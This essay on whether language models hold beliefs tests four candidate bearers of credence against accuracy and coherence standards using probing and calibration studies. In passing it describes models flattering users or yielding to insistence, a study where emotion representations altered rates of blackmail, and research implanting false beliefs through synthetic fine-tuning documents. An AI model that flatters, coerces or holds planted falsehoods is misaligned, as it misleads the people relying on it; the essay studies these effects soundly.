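Harding restricts her criteria to representations in a system's components, not those we attribute to a whole person. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are also about components. The raw mixture, the idealized author and the assistant persona are not components, and none comes with an identified internal state that a probe could decode. The standards therefore have to apply to the numbers that their rules assign.

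| Standard | Version for a speaker or mixture | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The numbers are mostly right where we can expect the model to know the answer | An independent explanation of the model's success |
| Coherence | The numbers fit together, cover logical combinations and survive rewording | A way to take a second reading of the same state |
| Uniformity | One way of eliciting the number works across subjects | Most of its difficulty |
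| Use | The number predicts what else the candidate says and does | Direct evidence of causation |

Accuracy is meant to help explain why a model succeeds, so we would have to show that its accuracy on questions like which country Tokyo is in accounts for its success at something else, such as planning a trip. Accuracy can't explain the model's success at answering those questions, because success there just means answering correctly.

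If a probe gives incoherent readings, a researcher can fit a different probe to the same activations to check whether the first probe was at fault. Questioning the assistant doesn't allow the same check, because each new question is a new prompt, which may change the belief it was meant to measure.

The assistant meets the uniformity standard almost trivially, because anyone can ask it "How likely is it that...?" about any subject. With a probe, finding that a direction identified from sentences about cities also works for sentences about numbers is a real discovery. The standard is harder to meet for the idealized author than for the assistant, since a prompt that produces a good rheumatologist may produce a poor historian.

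To test for use, a researcher can alter an internal state and watch the output change. To alter the assistant's credence about knuckles, they must either change the prompt, which also changes much else, or edit the activations, which is again a test of an internal state. The raw mixture does worse because its number is calculated from the output and so can't have guided that output.

Measurements of what a model says also depend on settings that have nothing to do with belief. Keeling and Street discuss temperature, which controls how predictable a model's text is. With only two possible answers, a temperature of *T* raises each answer's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A "yes" with probability 0.70 at temperature 1 rises to 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at temperature 2. If the right answer is "no", the Brier score is 0.49 at temperature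 1, 0.71 at 0.5 and 0.37 at 2, although the model's weights are identical. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but they add that it still wouldn't explain why the frequency of an answer should reveal a credence.

The standards can lose more than this when they are adapted. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotion, where use has the strongest support because altering these representations changes how often models resort to blackmail or flattery. Accuracy has no direct analogue there, presumably because fear isn't true or false in the way a belief is. All four standards keep some content when applied to belief. The versions for speakers are closer to Davidson and Lewis than the originals are, since accuracy and coherence play the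 role of charity, and use plays the role of rationalization. An interpretationist will therefore think that little of importance has been lost.

### Stability over time

All four standards concern beliefs at a single time. We usually also expect people's beliefs to last, and to change sensibly when they learn something. The standard Bayesian rule for such changes is conditionalization, which says that someone who learns *E* should set their credence in *A* to their previous credence in *A* given *E*.

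Herrmann and Levinstein leave out a standard for how beliefs should change over time, for two reasons. Philosophers agree much less about rules for changing beliefs than about rules for beliefs at one time, and some deny that a person who fails to conditionalize is irrational. Researchers also had no sophisticated way of using probes to compare a model's beliefs at different times. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to require stability during training, when the weights are changing, but allow that requiring some stability within a conversation may be reasonable.

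The omission means that a candidate can do well on every standard in each context even if its credences change between contexts without good reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant's credence that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis is 0.15, and a user insists, without evidence, that it does. If people insist like this 1.2 times as often when a claim is true as when it is false, conditionalization raises the credence to about 0.17. A rise to 0.40 would be right only if people insisted nearly four times as often when the claim is true. Yet 0.40 is coherent if the credence in the negation falls to 0.60, and one worse answer barely affects average accuracy.

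Lewis would have considered this a serious gap. Elliott explains that a state counts as a particular belief partly because of how it would change with different evidence, even if that evidence never arrives. Elliott compares this to Karl's fear of clowns, which is partly a disposition to run from red noses, even if he never sees one.

There is some evidence that models' credences change without new information. Smolin and Wilder compared continuations of different runs of reasoning in two models. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which run was being continued, although the facts were the same. This is only a share of the variation, so it doesn't measure how far the credences moved.

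Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use probes to measure the stability of a model's beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but not have ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes the belief about Oslo more fragile. For a believed statement *P*, they take every other statement *x* that the model believes or suspends judgement on, and probe the model's activations for "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of *P* is the share of these suppositions under which its probability stays above a threshold. For the typical model among the 12 they tested, beliefs about city locations held under 88% of the suppositions on average, compared with 71% for beliefs about medical indications.

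They then challenged the models in conversation. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average than other beliefs to which the model gave similar probability. This suggests that a model's present state contains information, beyond its confidence in each answer, about which answers will change when challenged. However, the threshold for a belief to "survive" is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classes as beliefs. With three classes (true, false and neither), that can be barely more than a third, so the test is sometimes lenient.

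How much the omission matters depends on the candidate. The raw mixture should shift with context, because its weights are probabilities about who is writing. We fix the idealized author by specifying who it is. The omission matters most for the assistant, particularly when it works as an agent. Herrmann and Levinstein expect stability to become more relevant for models with lasting memory or long interactions. An agent that concludes at the start of a task that a library is missing needs to remember this an hour later, when it writes code that would use the library, and to change its mind if someone has installed it since.

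## The accuracy standard applied to the four candidates

If a candidate gives only yes-or-no verdicts, its accuracy is the share that are right. If it gives credences, Herrmann and Levinstein require it to do well on a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score. Either way, the test covers only questions whose answers we know and expect the model to know.

The two measures can rank people differently. Someone who answers 73% of a list of questions correctly and always claims certainty has an average Brier penalty of 0.27. Someone who answers 68% correctly and always claims a confidence of 0.68 has an average penalty of about 0.22, which is better despite the extra wrong answers.

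In the knuckle-cracking example the claim is false, so each candidate's penalty is the square of its credence.

| Candidate | Credence | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mixture | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| Assistant persona | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Internal probe | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Idealized author | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

A credence of 0.5 would get a penalty of 0.25, so the raw mixture does worse than total uncertainty would. The other three tie on yes-or-no verdicts, since all of their credences are below 0.5. The credences are invented, so this ranking isn't evidence about real models. Even with real credences, one claim would be too few to measure accuracy, because a candidate that gave 0 to every claim would score perfectly on this one.

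### Accuracy or reasonableness

Herrmann and Levinstein defend the standard mainly by arguing that beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. A traveller's true beliefs about the timetable help explain why she catches her trains. If a state inside a model often misrepresented which sentences are true, and the errors made no difference to the model's performance, calling the state a belief would explain very little.

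False beliefs can also lead to success. A traveller who thinks the 9:00 train leaves at 8:50 will rarely miss it. But it would be a strange coincidence if a system did well on thousands of different tasks because its errors all helped.

The standard resembles Davidson's principle of charity, and both are restricted to easy questions. For a language model, these are the questions that its training text answers often and consistently, such as which country Tokyo is in. Unlike charity, which an interpreter assumes in order to begin, accuracy is a test that a candidate can fail.

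One could object that beliefs have to fit the believer's evidence, which may be misleading. Developers control a model's training data and prompts, so they could deceive it about almost anything, and the resulting errors would still be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might be a more appealing standard than accuracy philosophically, but they find it much harder to test. We can look up whether Tokyo is in Japan, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the high-quality text on the internet. They also think true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones.

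In a footnote, they allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) created models that partly fit this description by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a single false story, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. In one case, the false story was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

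The researchers implanted 24 such claims, normally one per model, and checked whether the models did more than repeat them. For the cake claim, they asked for code for a smart oven and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The models usually relied on what the documents had taught them. Most continued to do so even when told that they had just been trained on something false and asked to reason from first principles. The exceptions were models trained on claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it.

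The cake model is plausibly a believer that is reasonable but wrong. It was trained on thousands of consistent documents about baking, and little else it had learned ruled them out. The weaker results for gravity fit this interpretation, because a reasonable person resists testimony that contradicts most of physics. But fine-tuning pushes a model towards predicting its documents whether or not they are reliable, so the model may not have weighed any evidence.

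The accuracy standard can be applied to the cake model. Nobody who knew about the fine-tuning would expect the model to be right about cakes, so the test excludes questions about them, and the model can still be accurate about everything else. A model trained only on systematically false text would be a harder case. We would not expect it to have true beliefs on any question, so it could neither pass nor fail. We would have to compare its verdicts with what its training documents supported, which amounts to testing for reasonableness.

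The accuracy standard already takes some account of reasonableness, because we choose the questions by considering what the model could have learned from its training data. For a model trained mainly on true text, the reasonable answer to those questions is nearly always the true one, and the true answer is easier to look up than the reasonable one is to work out. Accuracy is therefore a good practical substitute for reasonableness when testing ordinary models, but it is a poor definition of belief.

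### What people write and what is true

The raw mixture's 0.695 is a bad credence in the knuckle claim but a good forecast of what people write about it. Suppose a test contains 1,000 false claims, and 69.5% of writers affirm each one. If we pick one writer at random for each claim, about 695 of the claims will get a "yes". As a forecast of the text, 0.695 is therefore calibrated, and its average penalty of 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.212 is the lowest any single number could get. As a credence in the claims themselves, it is off by 0.695 every time, because they are all false.

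Lin, Hilton and Evans drew attention to this problem in 2022 with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that measures how much models mimic human falsehoods. Other early work, including *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report, found that base models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. These findings are compatible if people's written answers to exam questions are mostly right but what they write about topics such as knuckle cracking is not.

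Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* how next-token training could produce calibrated answers. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most probable answer a probability of 70%, summed over all its phrasings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its loss by making every phrasing of that answer slightly less probable whenever the total is 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

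The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pre-training already makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Lowering the probability of an answer is easy only if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up giving that answer. The explanation therefore predicts that a base model will be well calibrated when it answers directly, but not when it has to work through a problem first.

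They tested this on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. For each question they sampled 50 answers from the model, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many of the 50 attempts gave other answers.

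None of this shows that the raw mixture is calibrated about truth in general. In the theorem, the "right" answer is whatever answer the data contain. That is normally the true answer for a trivia question, but it is often the false one in ordinary writing about a popular misconception. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect TruthfulQA to behave differently from their four question sets, because it isn't typical of the text the models learned from.

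Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) report Brier scores in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave six base models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the four answer letters. On average, the models chose the right answer 68% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.15. Their calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and the share of right answers, was 0.06.

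Neither study measured the raw mixture with no speaker specified. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues introduced each item as a multiple-choice question "with answer", and Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples in every prompt. Both methods give more weight to writers who know the answers. The raw mixture is calibrated about truth only where, for example, 70% of the claims that 70% of writers affirm are true, and there is no reason to expect this for claims about knuckles.

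### An author who is accurate by definition

The idealized author had the lowest penalty in the table, 0.0025, because we picked the specialist for being right. If "ideal" means "truthful and expert", the author is accurate by definition, so this accuracy is no evidence about the model.

To get evidence, we have to specify the author without using the answers we are about to check. "The writer of a rheumatology textbook" would work, because such a writer might be wrong about knuckles. The MMLU results for base models come from roughly this kind of test. The prompt implied a writer who answers exam questions, and the model's version of that writer was wrong about a third of the time.

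Accuracy in such a test might still belong to the character. Keeling and Street quote researchers who warn that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, which would not make it honest about its own confidence. However, imitating an expert's answers to new questions requires information about the subject. The author's accuracy is therefore good evidence that the information is somewhere in the model, although it doesn't establish that the model believes it.

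The idealized author raises a further difficulty when no human writer knew the answer. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, the question is whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. An honest astronomer would affirm neither "even" nor "odd". This candidate's rule sets the credence in a claim to the chance that a truthful expert would affirm it, so both claims get a credence near 0. One of them must be true, so the average Brier penalty is close to 0.5, whereas a credence of 0.5 in each would bring a penalty of only 0.25. The rule thus penalizes the author for honesty by treating silence as disbelief. It would be better to ask what credence the author would state.

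We could instead imagine an author who knows everything. That author would affirm whichever claim is true, but the model can't tell which one that is, so it should give each a probability of 0.5. This is a sensible credence, but it can't be the author's, because the author is certain. It measures the model's uncertainty about what the author would write. If anything has a credence of 0.5, it is whatever makes the prediction.

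The two versions also differ on answers that someone could work out but nobody has. Suppose one paper shows that a drug lowers a certain protein, and another shows that the protein causes a certain disease, but no one has read both. A typical expert would say that the disease has no known treatment. Conditioning on expert writers shifts weight among the speakers the model has learned to imitate, and none of them has connected the two findings. To predict what an all-knowing author would say, the model would have to connect them. So the more we idealize the author, the more the author's accuracy depends on the model's own reasoning.

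### The assistant's stated probabilities

Post-training makes models better at choosing answers and worse at judging how likely those answers are to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the chat versions of the same six models in the usual chat format. The share of right answers rose from 68% to 73%, but the average Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.23 and the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.22. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also reports overconfidence on MMLU in instruction-tuned models, whichever dataset they were tuned on.

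Those scores come from the probabilities of answer letters. The rule for the assistant persona uses the probability the assistant states, and on this test the stated percentages scored much worse. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The average Brier score was 0.55. Since exactly one option in four is correct, someone who said "25%" every time would have scored 0.19. The best of the six models, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.25.

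Part of the assistant's poor result comes from how the researchers asked. In the ordinary chat format, an answer in the assistant's turn counts as the model's own. When the researchers moved the same answer into the user's message, stated confidence fell by 18 percentage points on average and the Brier score improved by about 0.20. In a smaller test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, stated confidence was 11 points higher for answers presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it, although in these tests the researchers had often put a wrong answer in the assistant's turn.

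The six models are also far from the strongest available, and they had to state a percentage immediately. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities measured belief fairly well, especially in the strongest models. This doesn't conflict with these results, because Smolin and Wilder tested whether the stated number predicted a model's other replies, which it can do even if the belief behind them is wrong.

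One possible cause of the assistant's inaccuracy is that post-training rewards answers people like. Suppose 60% of raters believe that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. When the assistant states a probability *x* for the claim, those raters give it *x* points and the others give it 1 − *x*. The expected reward is

0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*,

which is highest at *x* = 1. The assistant would learn to be certain of a falsehood, for a Brier penalty of 1 instead of 0.0225. The numbers are invented, and real raters are often instructed to check facts. But the calculation shows that rewarding agreement does two kinds of damage. It replaces the truth with the majority's opinion, and it turns a modest majority into certainty.

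There is some evidence for the second kind. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models built from Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained only to predict example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third, trained by direct preference optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly worse calibrated. This fits their theory, because training to predict example answers uses a strictly proper score and preference training doesn't. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that the automated raters used in post-training often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are right.

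Preference training can't be the whole cause, since the label-smoothing paper found overconfidence after training on example answers alone. The paper attributes this to differences between the test questions and the tuning examples, which mean a model can be calibrated on one and not the other. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give the example text slightly less than full probability, reduced the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

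How much flattery contributes is less clear. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that if the models' main tendency were to agree with users, they would have been *more* confident in answers that users supplied. That is a fair point about their experiment, but their user only presented an exam question with an answer and expressed no opinion about it. We therefore can't infer from the result what the assistant would say to a user who insisted that cracking knuckles had ruined their hands.

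### When a probe knows better than the answer

Researchers have repeatedly found that a probe can identify right answers that the model itself gets wrong. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with model outputs on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and primitive by current standards. They asked each model questions from three datasets and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They also trained a linear probe on the final layer to classify question-and-answer pairs as correct or incorrect.

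For GPT-J, the probe raised accuracy from 61.8% to 62.5% on general yes-or-no questions, from 84.1% to 88.6% on science questions, and from 50.4% to 71.0% on a set of true and false statements. Much of this advantage came from better calibration. On the first two datasets, most disagreements between the probe and the model's answers arose because one of them was unsure. Confident contradictions, which might suggest that the model knew the truth and was lying, were common only on the third dataset, where the model's answers were no better than guesses and a better prompt might have helped.

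The probe had also been trained on thousands of labelled examples that the model hadn't seen. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled examples too, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the true and false statements, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 on the yes-or-no questions. So part of a probe's lead over a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may come from the probe's training on labelled examples.

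Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) designed a more demanding comparison in *Inside-Out*. For a given method of scoring answers, they define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has *hidden* knowledge if a score based on its internal computation does better than every score based on its output probabilities.

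They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musical works and the authors of books. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They compared a linear probe with three scores based on the output:

- the probability that the model would write the answer;
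- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

The probe had the highest knowledge score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its score was 40% higher than the best output-based score, though the gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when the researchers counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

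Their example from Gemma is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

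The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so its knowledge score is a perfect 1. But its numbers would be poor credences, since it gives the correct answer "Volvo" only 0.08. Its average Brier penalty over the six answers is 0.19, which is better than the 0.32 for the model's own judgement but only slightly better than the 0.22 for giving every answer 1/3. Hidden knowledge in this sense is an ability to rank answers, which isn't enough to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for credences.

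Liu and colleagues' point about training applies here too, because the probe was trained on labelled examples, whereas the "True" question required no training. Gekhman and colleagues reduce the worry by training the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could already answer. The probe could therefore have learned from its labels only how to recognize a correct answer, not the facts being tested. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the difference between Gemma and Llama suggests we shouldn't assume a gap of any particular size in other models.

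Even with these reservations, the probe has the best evidence of accuracy among the four candidates. In these experiments it extracted information that the models' answers left out, on obscure questions whose answers are hard to guess. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised the share of questions answered correctly from 21.2% to 23.7%. The gain was modest partly because the correct answer was often missing from the 1,000.

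### Truth and wide acceptance

A probe can be accurate on a test without detecting truth. To score a test, researchers need claims whose truth is settled and unambiguous, and on such claims other properties coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples are being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that detected any of these would get the same score as one that detected truth. Adding more claims of the same kind wouldn't help, because these properties would coincide with truth on those too.

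Researchers can remove some coincidences by choosing different sentences. Probes that scored well on simple affirmative statements failed when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated ones. Testing popular misconceptions helps distinguish truth from what most people believe. Gekhman and colleagues' questions about obscure facts, such as who released a little-known album, also help because most people have no opinion about the answers.

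Truth is much harder to separate from acceptance by experts. We know that a popular belief about knuckles is a misconception because researchers have studied it and other experts accept the result. Any claim settled enough to go into the test has been studied and accepted in the same way.

The implanted falsehoods avoid this problem, because Slocum and colleagues decided what the training documents would say. Using linear probes, they found that the model's internal representations of these falsehoods often resembled those of genuine knowledge. So the probes weren't detecting truth, which fine-tuning can't change. A probe for *belief* should give this result, since a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should represent that claim as true. But we would also expect this result if the probes detected what the model's training documents commonly assert.

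The most implausible claims count slightly against that second explanation, because their representations could still be distinguished from those of genuine knowledge even after training on 40,000 documents. But the model had presumably read far more about the real law of gravity in pre-training, so counting assertions might give the same result. The most informative questions would be ones where a model has come to disagree with accepted opinion, perhaps about whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Researchers can't include those questions in an accuracy test because nobody can yet supply the correct labels.

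## The coherence standard applied to the four candidates

Nobody can check a candidate's accuracy on whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, because nobody knows the answer. But a candidate that gives "even" a credence of 0.8 and "odd" a credence of 0.6 has gone wrong whatever the answer is. A test of coherence looks for conflicts like this one, so it can cover questions that an accuracy test has to leave out. The standard that Herrmann and Levinstein propose has three parts:

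- Consistency: yes-or-no verdicts are logically consistent, or nearly so, and credences roughly obey the probability axioms.
- Richness: a method that gives a verdict on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" also gives one on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Stability under rewording: "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict, because they describe the same arrangement.

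They give three reasons for the coherence standard. First, decision theorists define credences over every logical combination of the propositions an agent considers, and many separate arguments conclude that rational credences obey the probability axioms. If beliefs are to help explain why language models succeed, they should at least approximately meet these conditions. Second, someone who learns that a model strongly believes that Paris is in France should be able to infer that it strongly disbelieves the negation, but they can't if the measurement depends on phrasing. Third, coherence lets us see the model as having roughly one view of the world. If it were sure that seven is larger than two but doubted that two is smaller than or equal to seven, we wouldn't know what it believed about the two numbers.

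The argument from theory is the weakest of the three, since people get by with credences that violate the axioms. The argument from measurement is more persuasive, but it concerns the method of measuring beliefs as much as the believer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that reports may be incoherent either because the underlying beliefs violate the axioms or because the method of estimating those beliefs distorts them. Much of the difficulty in applying the standard is telling these two causes apart.

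### Averages of coherent speakers

The raw mixture looks like the candidate most likely to fail, because it combines speakers who contradict each other. In fact, an average of coherent credences is always coherent if the weights stay fixed. Suppose each speaker *i* has a coherent credence *c*ᵢ(*A*) in every proposition *A*, and the weights *w*ᵢ are never negative, add up to 1 and are the same for every proposition. The mixture is m(*A*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*A*), and it obeys each of the axioms:

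- m(*A*) is never negative, because it is a sum of products of numbers that are never negative.
- If *A* is logically certain, every *c*ᵢ(*A*) is 1, so m(*A*) = Σ *w*ᵢ = 1.
- If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, then *c*ᵢ(*A* or *B*) = *c*ᵢ(*A*) + *c*ᵢ(*B*) for every speaker. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives m(*A* or *B*) = m(*A*) + m(*B*).

Disagreement among the speakers doesn't make the mixture incoherent. An equal mixture of a geographer and a flat-earther gives "the Earth is flat" a probability of about 0.5 and its negation about 0.5, which is coherent but very inaccurate.

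However, the proof is about credences, and the rule for the raw mixture averages each writer's chance of *affirming* a claim. Those chances are coherent if every possible writer has a firm and consistent opinion about everything, but not if some writers withhold judgement. The honest astronomer will affirm "the number of stars is even or odd" but neither half, so the chances are 1 for the whole claim and 0 for each half. We should therefore average credences instead, to give the mixture its best chance of meeting the standard.

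### How a question changes the weights

The proof also requires the same weights for every proposition, which is hard to arrange when the only way to consult a model is to give it text. Suppose there are two coherent speakers, one with a credence of 0.9 in *X* and the other with a credence of 0.1. A researcher asks the model about *X* and then, in a fresh conversation, about not-*X*.

| Question | Weights | Answer |
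|---|---|---|
| Is *X* true? | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 |
| Is not-*X* true? | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58 |

The answers add up to 1.24. If both questions had used weights of 0.7 and 0.3, not-*X* would have got 0.34 and the total would have been 1.

The change in weights is plausible. Let *X* be the claim that astronauts landed on the Moon. Texts by doubters contain "Were the Moon landings faked?" more often than "Did astronauts land on the Moon?" If switching to the "faked" wording favours the doubter by a factor of 3.5, then by Bayes' rule the doubter's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the believer's falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

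The model need not be incoherent here, and it is a mistake to treat the two numbers as readings of one set of credences. The 0.66 is the mixture's credence in *X* given one question, and the 0.58 is its credence in not-*X* given another. No axiom requires these to add up to 1, just as none requires the chance of rain under dark clouds and the chance of a dry day under a clear sky to add up to 1.

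Matta and colleagues would object to excusing the model, because they argue that separate prompts don't create separate probability spaces. Someone asked in one conversation whether it will rain, and in another whether it will be rainy and cold, still shouldn't give the second a higher probability. That is right about a believer whose credences concern the weather, but a base model's answer also depends on who is probably writing, and the question is evidence about that. The two positions are compatible if the model's answers are poor estimates of any credence about the weather.

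The raw mixture is therefore consistent in theory, but in practice its answers change when a question is reworded. A researcher could average the answers over many wordings, but the result would depend on which wordings they chose.

### A coherent view that nobody holds

Even with fixed weights, the mixture may have opinions that none of its speakers has. Suppose it gives equal weight to a pessimist and an optimist. Let *E* be the claim that a new bridge in Lisbon will open on time, and *H* the claim that a new tunnel in Oslo will. The pessimist has a credence of 0.1 in each, while the optimist has 0.8 in *E* and 0.9 in *H*. Both think the projects are unrelated, so learning about the bridge wouldn't change either's opinion about the tunnel.

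The mixture's credence in *H* is (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5, and its credence in *E* is (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45. Because each speaker treats the claims as independent, the pessimist's credence in both together is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the optimist's is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The mixture's credence in both is the average, 0.365, so its credence in *H* given *E* is 0.365/0.45 = 0.811. News that the bridge opened on time raises its credence in the tunnel claim from 0.5 to 0.811, although both speakers consider the news irrelevant to that claim.

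This happens because *E* raises the optimist's weight from 1/2 to 8/9. That increase could be sensible if the weights measured how far each forecaster deserves to be trusted. Someone who trusted two forecasters equally, and saw one do much better on the bridge, should trust that one more about the tunnel. But the weights in the raw mixture measure how likely each speaker is to be writing, so a sentence reporting that the bridge opened on time raises the optimist's weight only because optimists tend to write such sentences.

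The mixture thus satisfies the probability axioms, but it doesn't let us see the model as having one view of the world, which is what Herrmann and Levinstein wanted from the axioms. At best, the mixture amounts to a view of its own, which includes a connection between Lisbon and Oslo that no speaker would defend.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports a test of base models (pre-trained only) from five families. When the prompt supplied evidence, the larger and more capable models changed their credences in ways that agreed better with Bayes' theorem. We would expect this of a believer that weighs evidence, but also of a mixture that keeps revising its estimate of who is writing, since that revision follows Bayes' theorem too.

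### Tokens and propositions

So far the argument has assumed that we can read a credence off the model's output at all. Keeling and Street object that output probabilities attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions, so we need a principle that connects them. They consider three and reject each. Suppose a model replies to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" with these probabilities, which are invented:

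| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| "Absolutely" | 0.08 |
| "No" | 0.16 |
| "Probably" | 0.24 |
| Anything else | 0.12 |

The simplest principle sets the model's credence at 0.40, the probability of "Yes", but this leaves out replies such as "Absolutely" that affirm the claim just as well. All the affirmative replies together total 0.48, and the denials total 0.16. If we used these totals as the credences in the claim and its negation, they would add up to 0.64 rather than 1. The model would then count as incoherent merely because some of the probability goes to replies that neither affirm nor deny the claim. We can avoid this by dividing the affirmative total by the total for affirmations and denials, which gives 0.48/0.64 = 0.75.

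Keeling and Street reply that this repair ignores "Probably". Ignoring a stray word like "triangle" was justified because it expresses no attitude to the claim, but "Probably" does express one. Including it would mean combining the probability that the model produces a word with the degree of confidence that the word expresses, and there is no obvious way to combine these two scales. Even a principle that did so would give different results for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", because the model's output probabilities differ between the two questions.

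The best reply is that we don't need an equation between the two. The height of mercury in a tube is a length, not a temperature, and different thermometers have different scales. We trust them because a single temperature explains their readings and predicts new ones. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder treat credence as a hidden quantity and estimate from data how each kind of reply depends on it. On this approach, "Probably" is another reading, and we learn what it indicates by seeing which decisions and stated numbers go with it.

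Their results support the approach for strong models. They compared predictions based on all of a model's other replies with predictions based only on the probability it stated. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. For weak models, it was a significantly worse summary, and the hidden belief was much less coherently related to what the models did.

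This reply meets the demand for a bridge principle but answers only part of the objection. Keeling and Street anticipate averaging over many wordings, and they ask why signs of a credence should reliably show up in the result. Successful prediction is a reason to think they do, but it doesn't explain how. The reply also gives little support to the raw mixture as a candidate. A base model's probability of "Yes" may measure something very well, but that hidden quantity could just as well be the share of writers who would say yes.

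### Testing what the assistant says

Most tests of coherence ask a chat model for probabilities and check whether they are consistent with one another. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) is an early example, based on a method that psychologists had used on people. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 12 pairs of weather events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and 12 pairs of political events. For each pair, they asked for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B", "A or B" and "B and not A".

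They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. For example, the probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain should equal the probability of rain or cold. The models were often incoherent, and in the same way as people. The errors grew with the number of extra terms on one side of the equation. Larger models did better than smaller ones in each family, but none was perfectly coherent.

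Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. Suppose someone judges how likely an event is by imagining *N* cases and counting those in which it happens, then allows for the small sample by adding β imaginary cases in which it happens and β in which it doesn't. If the underlying probability is θ, the average report is (*N*θ + β)/(*N* + 2β). With *N* = 8 and β = 1, the calculation for rain and cold could go as follows (the probabilities are invented):

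| Event | Underlying probability | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Cold without rain | 0.20 | 0.26 |
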